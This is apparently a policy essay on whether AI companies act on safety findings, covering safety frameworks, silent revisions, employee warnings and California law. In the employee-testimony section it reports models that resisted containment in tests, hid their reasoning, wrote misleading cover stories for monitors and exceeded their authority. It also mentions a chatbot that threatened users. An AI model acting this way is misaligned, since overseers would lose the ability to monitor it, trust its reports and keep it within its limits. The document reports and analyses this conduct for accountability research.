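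That is a reasonable way to measure accountability, but only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A detailed account of how a company guards its weights could also help someone steal them. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company had documented each of the three security measures, so the others could probably disclose more.

The 53% is best read as the share of promises that an outsider can confirm. Some points were easy to get. Companies that make no audio or images automatically passed the indicators on watermarking them, which raised the average for that commitment to 92%. All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, which they would presumably do anyway to attract customers. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and they may behave better than the rest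 or just write more down. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed on 76% of the items, and the whole team then settled the rest. The evidence stops at the end of 2024.

A larger gap for this report is that no indicator covers whether a company changed a release because of a test. A company could test its model thoroughly, publish alarming results, release the model unchanged and lose no points. The closest indicator covers whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. Only Google and Inflection met it, partly because they had built safety assessments into their pre-launch process.

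### What the frameworks commit companies to

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that twelve had done so and six had not. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from the way industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. A framework got 10% on a criterion for barely acknowledging it, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one.

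Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice, and Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational. Comparing the companies with one another is fairer. A developer that copied the best provision any of the twelve companies had written for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

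Many of the gaps are in the rules for acting on a finding. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development, and do not make clear who makes the final decision. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. If a framework forbids "severe" risk without defining the term, nobody can show that the company has exceeded the limit.

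Stelling and colleagues judged only what the frameworks contain, so a company could score well and then ignore its framework. They give the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share test results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, a document much like a system card. Grok 4 also exceeded the specific capability thresholds for hacking in a draft of the framework. The final version, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds.

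The method would also give full marks for having a threshold, even one set far too high to catch anything. Choosing between 25% and 50% on a criterion is a matter of judgement, although Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning for all 780 scores. SaferAI, which carried out the study, disclosed in it that it had helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%.

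### Changes that companies don't announce

Anthropic replaced its highest-scoring framework in February 2026, after the assessment closed. Companies revise these documents often, and a reader of only the latest version can't tell what was removed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much of each revision the companies explained.

Zhu first identified the *material* changes, which alter what a commitment requires, such as who must act, when, or how firmly. The next step was to read the company's own account of the revision, for example a changelog or blog post. A change is *announced* if that account tells the reader that the commitment changed and in which direction. It is *partially announced* if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without saying how it changed. Otherwise it is *silent*. The silent revision rate has two versions:

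strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Suppose a developer changes ten commitments. Its blog post properly describes four of them. It covers three more only with the phrase "updated its testing procedures", which doesn't reveal that the tests are now optional. It omits the last three, including a promise to let outsiders examine new models. The strict rate counts both the vaguely described changes and the omitted ones, so it is (3 + 3) ÷ 10, or 60%. The lenient rate counts only the omitted ones, so it is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%.

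Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven developers. xAI made four of the revisions and published no account of them, so Zhu calculated disclosure rates from the other eight. Of the 392 material changes in those eight, 64% were not clearly announced under a strict standard, and 30% were unannounced even under a lenient one. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold as a substantial acceleration of AI research, "e.g. 2x" the rate of 2020–2024. The next version dropped the number and the dates, while the announcement said the company had "sharpened" its capability levels.

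Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. These figures exclude 173 new commitments. If every new commitment counted as a strengthening, the share would fall to about 48%. A new commitment may matter more or less than an old one, so neither percentage shows whether the frameworks got weaker overall.

Under the strict standard, the companies also did not clearly announce 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Structural secrecy, Diane Vaughan's explanation for what NASA's senior managers didn't know, could account for some of the missing detail, because people who write changelogs tend to summarise by theme. But Zhu notes that it doesn't explain why unfavourable changes are left out more often. Zhu doesn't conclude that the companies meant to hide them, since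 the writers may be keener to describe what is new.

The main weakness is that language models did most of the coding. A Claude model made the first pass and repeated it three times, and two other Claude models checked a sample of 50 items. Zhu, the only human coder, also wrote the rules and settled disputes. In the sample, agreement on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The strict rate in the sample was 52% and 55% according to the two checking models and 58% according to Zhu. The broad result therefore holds, but the exact percentages may be wrong.

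Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies Zhu studied. Its largest revision had a strict rate of 67%, slightly above the average, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

### Four companies and the promise to pause

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached specified dangers. Some of the weakened pledges depend on what competitors do.

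Zhu's comparison of the documents helps confirm this. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Unlike the previous version, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to the risk from competitors' models when deciding whether to release it.

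The Future of Life Institute's index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts reviewed public material collected up to 3 June and survey responses from five of the companies. They gave each company a letter grade in each area, using their own weights, and the institute averaged the results. These are some of the grades. "Existential safety" covers preparations for keeping control of far more capable AI.

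| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The grades are informed opinions more than measurements. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the seven disagreed. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- for their safety frameworks although neither has published one, and the institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.

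The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and it publishes the grades partly to put pressure on companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that let customers download their models and build in their own safety controls. A different panel might well have graded more generously. The finding about pause pledges depends much less on the panel, because anybody can compare the old and new frameworks.

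### Anthropic's framework before and after

The first version of Anthropic's framework, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the research organisation GovAI. Version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), kept that commitment. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), replaced it on 24 February 2026.

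| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model needs stronger safeguards that aren't ready | Use equally protective interim measures; if that fails, withdraw the model or delete its weights | Explain the remaining risk, and why the benefits justify it, in a public report |
| A new model in training is as capable as one that needs stronger security | Pause training until the security is in place | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
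| Competitors go ahead without safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own requirements, but would admit the overall risk and press the US government to act | Anthropic may go ahead, but must describe the competition and its own efforts to get regulation |
| Regular public reporting | Summaries of test results and safeguards with each release | A risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

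In the first of the two situations in version 3.0, Anthropic has or will soon have a model that could greatly speed up research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained. Neither covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is the most dangerous situation in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues and probably also the most likely one.

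The revision also shifted the burden of proof. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to show that its safeguards were adequate before it continued, whereas version 3.0 lets it continue unless it has good evidence about its competitors. Anthropic acknowledges in the new version that in many cases it won't have enough information to know whether either situation applies.

The old promise was less firm than critics may suggest. A footnote in version 2.2 of the policy already said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without them. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post in favour of the change, adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy, although readers easily got the impression that it had bound itself.

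In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial didn't show clearly that the risk was high, and by the time such a study finished, more powerful models were available.
- Governments had acted slowly, and the political mood had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
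- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

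The argument about competitors is valid but incomplete, and a CFC producer could have made much the same argument in 1980. But a promise to pause is meant partly to restrain a company under competitive pressure, and it can't do so if it lapses whenever a competitor is close.

The framework's history fits the view that companies choose which findings to act on based on cost. Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to build the classifiers that block biological weapons requests, and that it met that level of safeguards "at reasonable costs". It changed the policy before reaching the levels where compliance might have been very expensive. In a smaller example, Anthropic excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the security standard for those safeguards in May 2025, the month it first activated them. It said that few employees could steal a model and that such theft made little difference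 to the risks in question.

Anthropic was open about removing the pause commitment, and Zhu counts this as an announced change. But 58 of the revision's 86 material changes were not clearly announced, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of other abilities that might need stronger safeguards. The changelog entry is two sentences and a link to the blog post. Anthropic offers marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, the largest rewrite.

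In return, the public got the risk reports. thezvi was sceptical of them at first but concluded that the August 2026 report disclosed a lot of alarming information that Anthropic could have withheld. Much of what outsiders know about the company's training errors and the gap in its classifiers comes from these reports. The revision therefore reduced what Anthropic had promised to do but made its conduct easier to check.

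### OpenAI's reading of its own rule

A company can dispute what its safety framework requires without changing the framework. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it had rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Since January 2026, California has required large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a breach could lead to fines.

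OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards apply only when a model combines high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and the judgement of its staff, including its Safety Advisory Group, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test for it. OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

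The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks without help. It also said OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

OpenAI's interpretation makes practical sense, because a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything. The timing is harder to defend, because OpenAI published this narrower reading alongside the model that benefited from it, so readers can't tell whether the company had always understood the rule that way. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI overrode its own finding, whereas under OpenAI's reading the finding never triggered the promise.

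Anthropic's framework has had the same problem. Under version 2.2, where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the judgement of its chief executive or the official in charge of the policy, and would try to clarify the wording in the next update. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI's leaders give up their power to override the Safety Advisory Group. Doing so would not have changed OpenAI's decision in this case, because OpenAI says the group agreed with the release.

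### How fast AI was speeding up AI research

Anthropic's February framework includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company's working definition is a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic considers this acceleration dangerous because it could make every other risk from AI develop much faster.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), published in May, criticises Anthropic's first risk report, which covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6, for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. In its August report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not believe AI had yet doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

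METR then examined internal data from Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Help from AI probably explained most of the increase. In a review of the August report, also published in November, METR said Anthropic had understated the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too.

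On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. The company said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows either basis.

The August and November statements are less contradictory than they look. In August, Anthropic compared its research with what it could have done without AI. METR compared recent progress with progress between March 2024 and October 2025, while the threshold refers to the pace of 2018–2024. Anthropic could therefore have understated the speed-up in August even if it had not yet reached the threshold.

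It is also unclear how much METR's work influenced the announcement. The short gap of five days suggests some connection. But a company preparing to sell shares has another strong reason to disclose a risk it knows about, since investors can sue over what it leaves out.

Meeting the threshold had limited consequences under the February text. Anthropic had to obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report on a model that met it. The company had also set itself tasks such as keeping central records of all critical AI development and trying ambitious new security projects. It had to delay development only in the two situations that depend on competitors.

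The stricter version 2.2 required any model able to cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI development to have, at a minimum, security strong enough to stop governments from stealing it, and committed Anthropic to specifying the safeguards before training or deploying such a model. Anthropic removed that requirement less than nine months before it said it had met the new threshold. Nobody can know whether Anthropic would have paused under the old version, because the footnote about competitors might have let it continue.

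## What employees say about how warnings are received

Employees can describe warnings that never left the company, which audits of public documents can't detect. Some of them wrote the warnings and saw what happened next. But those who talk to reporters are self-selected, many withhold their names, and most saw only part of the decision they describe.

### The promised 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where *compute* means the capacity of the chips that train and run AI models. In May 2024, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 within days.

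Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Goldman (2024) quotes Leike urging the colleagues who stayed to "ship" the cultural change OpenAI needed.

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got anything close to the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024). They said executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

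It is not entirely clear that OpenAI broke its promise. One source said nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. At an even 5% a year, the team would have been due only about 4% after ten months. The refused requests and the disbanding are better evidence of a broken promise, because a company that planned to provide most of the compute later would be unlikely to disband the team in its first year. OpenAI may have spent the compute on similar work elsewhere in the company, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

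The executives knew what the team wanted and turned it down, overriding its warnings about compute. They may have had a research reason, since Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike by setting out an approach that relied more on testing current models than on theories about future ones. But five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023, which suggests the team's budget depended partly on its leader's standing. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start.

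Fortune (2024) named eight other researchers who left OpenAI around that time. By July 2026, Leike and two of the eight, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Todor Markov, were at Anthropic, and John Schulman was chief scientist at Thinking Machines, another AI developer. They may have moved to companies where they expected people to listen to them. Because they now work for OpenAI's competitors, anything they say about OpenAI today warrants some caution.

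### Exit agreements

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement not to criticise it. If they broke the agreement, or even acknowledged that this clause existed, OpenAI could take back shares they had already earned. Employees were told they would lose the shares if they refused to sign. After the news site Vox reported the terms, Altman said he had not known about the provision on taking back shares, was "genuinely embarrassed", and had never used it. OpenAI then released former employees from the ban on criticism.

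Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their shares or both. A threat can keep people quiet even if nobody carries it out, so silence from people who left before May 2024 is poor evidence that they were satisfied.

One former employee's refusal to sign exposed the practice, according to AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI. The complaint changed OpenAI's conduct, but only after it became public, and the change required little of the company.

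### The right to warn

In June 2024, thirteen people, most of them former OpenAI employees, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They said AI companies had retaliated against people who spoke out about safety, according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*.

| Request to AI companies | What OpenAI did |
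|---|---|
| Don't forbid criticism about risks, or take away earned pay because of it | Dropped the clause shortly before the letter |
| Give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Opened an anonymous line in April 2024, but its own departments handle the reports |
| Let staff raise concerns openly if they protect trade secrets | Published a policy that confirms their right to report to government agencies |
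| Don't punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed | Made no such promise in that policy |

The first two changes came before the letter, so the letter can't have caused them. OpenAI says its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and that some may also go to a board committee. The company still distinguishes between raising a concern and revealing a trade secret, which leaves the fourth request largely unmet.

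Other companies moved more slowly. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found that Anthropic had three internal reporting channels but no public policy that November, although it planned to share more. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their policies, points out that none of the major developers released figures on how well their systems worked. Companies also differ over whether to embrace legal protection such as California's, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

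All four requests concern an employee's freedom to speak. A company could grant every one of them and still override each warning it received.

Complaints of retaliation have continued. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that a former xAI engineer sued in June 2026, alleging that the company had fired him for raising safety concerns. This is one side's account and is hard to judge from outside, as is the dispute over why OpenAI dismissed three safety employees that autumn.

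### Testimony under oath

In the spring of 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said Sam Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the internal board that reviews models before release, and that he had not been telling the truth (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). The board can't warn about a model it doesn't review, so this would be a more basic failure than overriding a warning.

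Piedmont Exedra reports that McCauley, a former director, described a similar problem at board level, where directors had "real doubts" that they could trust what Altman told them. Directors who can't rely on the chief executive's account will miss warnings that only the chief executive can pass on.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for highly capable AI, testified that the company had shifted from research towards products. She left after learning that it would dissolve her team, because she saw no other job there that would let her continue the work. Piedmont Exedra's account of her testimony puts the end of the Superalignment team in late 2024, about six months after Kahn reported it. The newspaper may have made the mistake, but it shows why documents written at the time are better evidence than recollections two years later.

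Oaths and cross-examination discourage lying, but they don't make the witnesses a fair sample. Lawyers for Musk, who owns a rival AI company, called Campbell to support his case. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports an OpenAI employee's testimony that Musk had called him a "jackass" for challenging Musk over AI safety. The jury sided with OpenAI, which had argued that Musk sued too late, so the verdict doesn't establish whether Murati's account was accurate.

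### Pacing the Frontier

A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, employees of several AI developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automating AI research could make progress too fast for people to understand or control, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

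SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers on 28 July, the first day. By 2 August there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026). thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count from the first evening that compares the number of signers with the number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Employer | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
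|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares can't be read as poll results, because someone who hadn't signed by that evening may have disagreed, agreed but preferred not to sign, or not yet heard of the statement. Senior people were much more likely to sign than employees overall. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. thezvi noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing.

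Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, but it was closer to a joint request from staff and executives to the government than a warning to company leaders. Senior figures at both companies had signed it, and Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism eight weeks earlier, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Endorsing the statement committed neither company to delaying anything.

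The careful wording also hides disagreement. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, complained that the statement played down the danger. thezvi thought the vagueness was deliberate and right because it let people with different views sign.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list saved on the first day, and the signers' comments in it are more informative about working conditions. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that safety across the industry gets well-intentioned but momentary attention before "it's right back to the race again". Swante Scholz of Google worried about contributing to that race. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic had seen competition put pressure on companies to cut corners, but didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google signed while warning that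 badly planned attempts to slow AI could do more harm than good.

These comments support the idea that competition makes warnings harder to act on. But they describe a general pressure rather than what happened to particular warnings, and they come from only 70 people.

Of the 1,134 signers, 267 (nearly one in four) withheld their names, a high proportion for a statement that their employers supported. Some may have feared trouble at work, and others may just have wanted to avoid arguments with strangers online.

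### Models that staff don't want to release

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, reports that by November many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. It draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies. They said some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. They also described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

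An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson added that the company might slow down even when this was costly, and that it had already delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security. Neither reply contradicts the claim that many employees are worried.

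Two dozen people are well under 1% of the roughly 16,000 employees the two companies had on LinkedIn in July, and some of the sources may not have been employees. "Many" could mean half the safety staff or a small minority. But few people have worked with these models, so a handful of informed witnesses may be more informative than a large poll. In OpenAI's published tests, GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor and GPT-6.1 Astra had exceeded its authority, which supports part of what the sources said.

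Some employees told Mills that executives were out of touch with how severe the risks were. If they are right, the warnings fail at belief, the second of the five steps from finding to effect. But that is hard to reconcile with the executives' public statements. Altman has praised a proposal for industry-wide limits, and Amodei has written about slowing AI development. They may believe the warnings but feel unable to act alone.

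Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety. Later events can test this prediction because it concerns unreleased models. The best evidence would be a dated internal objection, the evidence behind it, and the terms on which the company later released the model.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

Press accounts can overstate how often a company ignores safety warnings, because employees whose concerns were addressed have little reason to call a reporter. Suppose 200 employees raise concerns in a year and the company's leaders act on 150 of them. If 2% of the satisfied employees and 20% of the frustrated ones call a reporter, the reporter hears from three satisfied employees and ten frustrated ones. About three-quarters of the sources would say the company ignores warnings, although it ignored only a quarter of them.

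At a second company, leaders act on 50 of 200 concerns, but everybody is afraid of being fired, so only 2% of the employees who raised concerns talk to the reporter. The reporter hears from three frustrated employees and one satisfied one. The second company ignores three times as many warnings as the first, but the reporter hears fewer than a third as many complaints about it.

Much of the public testimony concerns OpenAI, which may have the worst problems, the employees most willing to talk, or the most reporters covering it. We therefore can't rank developers by how often their staff complain.

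Financial interests also make individual accounts harder to assess. Markov, one of twelve former OpenAI employees who asked to submit arguments in Musk's case in 2025, told Fortune (2025) that a large fraction of his savings was in OpenAI shares and that he stood to lose a lot if Musk won. A statement against the speaker's financial interest deserves extra weight. Someone who has joined a competitor, founded a campaign group or sued a former employer may have reasons to exaggerate, while a current employee with valuable shares has reasons to stay quiet.

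Several sources who agree are not much better than one if they all heard the same story. Records made at the time are much stronger evidence. The quarterly chip budgets and the refused requests would settle most of the argument about the 20% promise. The emails sent before the Hugging Face intrusion are unusually good evidence because they contain both the warning and the executives' answer.

### No good survey

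There appears to be no published survey, with a known sample and response rate, of whether staff at AI companies can raise concerns and whether anything happens as a result. Such a survey could reach employees who never talk to reporters.

AIWI has begun a survey with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks about barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns. AIWI plans to publish a report but had no results as of early December 2026. Anyone at these companies can volunteer, and every question is optional, including the one about where they work, so the results may reveal what stops people from speaking up but can't show how common each problem is. AIWI promises on the website to collect no metadata but also says it monitors metadata to catch false responses, which may put off the most cautious employees.

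*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers about their attitudes to AI, not about how employers treat warnings. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) quotes a co-author of a US government-commissioned report, who said in March 2024 that the level of concern among workers at leading developers was "difficult to overstate". That doesn't show how often companies acted on those concerns. Interviews cited in *Call on AI Companies* suggest that many employees don't know, understand or trust their employer's whistleblowing policy, but interviews can't measure how many.

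A useful survey would ask every employee, not just those who volunteer to answer, whether they had raised a safety concern in the past year, whether anyone replied, and what changed.

### Employees who say that concerns count

Some employees describe safety concerns that changed decisions. In the clearest example, Saachi Jain said OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short on safety. Jain was speaking for the company, so the statement isn't independent, but the missed October launch supports it.

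Most other favourable testimony is less direct. In a message supporting the July statement, Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams "have to sprint" every few months to prevent new risks. This implies that their work has effects, though Perez also expected the teams to face problems that need more time. Leike has continued doing alignment work at Anthropic since leaving OpenAI in protest, which suggests he has some confidence that the work matters there. Good pay and interesting research could also explain why people stay.

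Detailed accounts from ordinary employees whose warnings changed a release are rare. Companies could still be heeding warnings often, since employees who got the change they wanted have no grievance to publicise and may be bound by confidentiality. The most persuasive account would come from someone who had left the company, owned no shares in it, and could name the warning and the change that followed.

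Employees have also had an effect by going outside their companies. AIWI credits one technology insider's testimony with shaping the European Union's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act, and another's reports to US regulators with contributing to a recall of two million vehicles. AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers and may overstate their influence, since laws and recalls have many causes. In both cases the insider reached officials who could make a company act, though neither case involved a leading AI developer's unreleased models.

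## What governments did with the findings

Unlike employees, who can only request changes, officials can require them. A safety finding can play one of three roles in a government action. It *caused* the action if officials would not have acted without it. It *shaped* the action if they would have acted anyway but the finding changed the terms. It *decorated* the action if they cited it to justify a decision they had already made on other grounds, which is the symbolic use of research that Karin Knorr described.

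A government's citation of a finding is weak evidence that the finding influenced its policy. US agencies must invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider them before issuing it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record they can defend in court.

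### How much evidence should come first

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued that evidence of a risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. They wanted more research on *marginal risk*, the danger that AI adds beyond existing tools. For example, if a chatbot's advice on making a poison is no better than a web search, blocking the advice prevents little. They also proposed a blueprint, much like a company's capability thresholds, that would match possible developments, such as a new ability or a demonstrated harm, with government responses.

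Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that the evidence is biased before any official sees it. Companies disclose selectively. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users. Researchers also study easily measured harms more than others, and an unprecedented harm leaves no data until it happens. Casper and colleagues compared some calls for more proof with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. They also pointed out that the 2024 article did not disclose the industry ties of five of its 17 authors. Those ties are a reason to read the article's argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

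Casper and colleagues make a more useful distinction between *substantive* rules, which limit what developers can do with AI systems, and *process* rules, which govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to document their tests. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt a reporting rule quickly, because the reports supply the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues listed 15 process rules and similar measures. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, while the United States and Britain had each adopted one by setting up a government institute to study AI risks.

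The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The 2024 article called for strong proof only before highly committal policy, and also for more transparency and an early warning system. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani said policy can speed up the production of evidence so that governments avoid "being paralyzed" without it. Disclosure rules are therefore a natural response to the evidence dilemma Bengio and colleagues describe. How much evidence should justify blocking a model remains unsettled.

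### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, it would have required developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year, and keep a way to shut models down. OpenAI opposed the bill, and eight of California's members of Congress wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical".

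Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even basic uses of a large model, without considering whether the setting was risky. He wrote that any California law had to be based on "empirical evidence and science", but that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

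Newsom's objection about size was probably not decisive, because a year later he signed a law that also covers only very large models. It is harder to tell how much his demand for evidence mattered. Senator Scott Wiener rejected the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis, saying that leading AI experts had helped write it. The state's main business lobby, CalChamber, thanked Newsom and said the bill would have stifled innovation.

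Newsom may have vetoed the bill mainly for economic reasons and cited the lack of evidence only as added justification. But he also took a step that someone who wanted better evidence would take. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), he announced with the veto that Fei-Fei Li and other researchers would help the state study where AI was heading.

### From an expert report to SB 53

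The resulting report by Bommasani and colleagues came out on 17 June 2025. It counted predictions and modelling as evidence, as well as observed harm. Twenty-two days later, Senator Scott Wiener expanded a narrower bill, SB 53, with provisions that drew on the report, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

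The research clearly shaped the law. Wiener named it as the source of the new provisions, and the legislature cited the experts' work in the statute. Wiener had been trying to regulate advanced AI since February 2024, so the report did not cause the law, but it may have given Newsom a respectable reason to sign the bill after vetoing the previous one on the subject.

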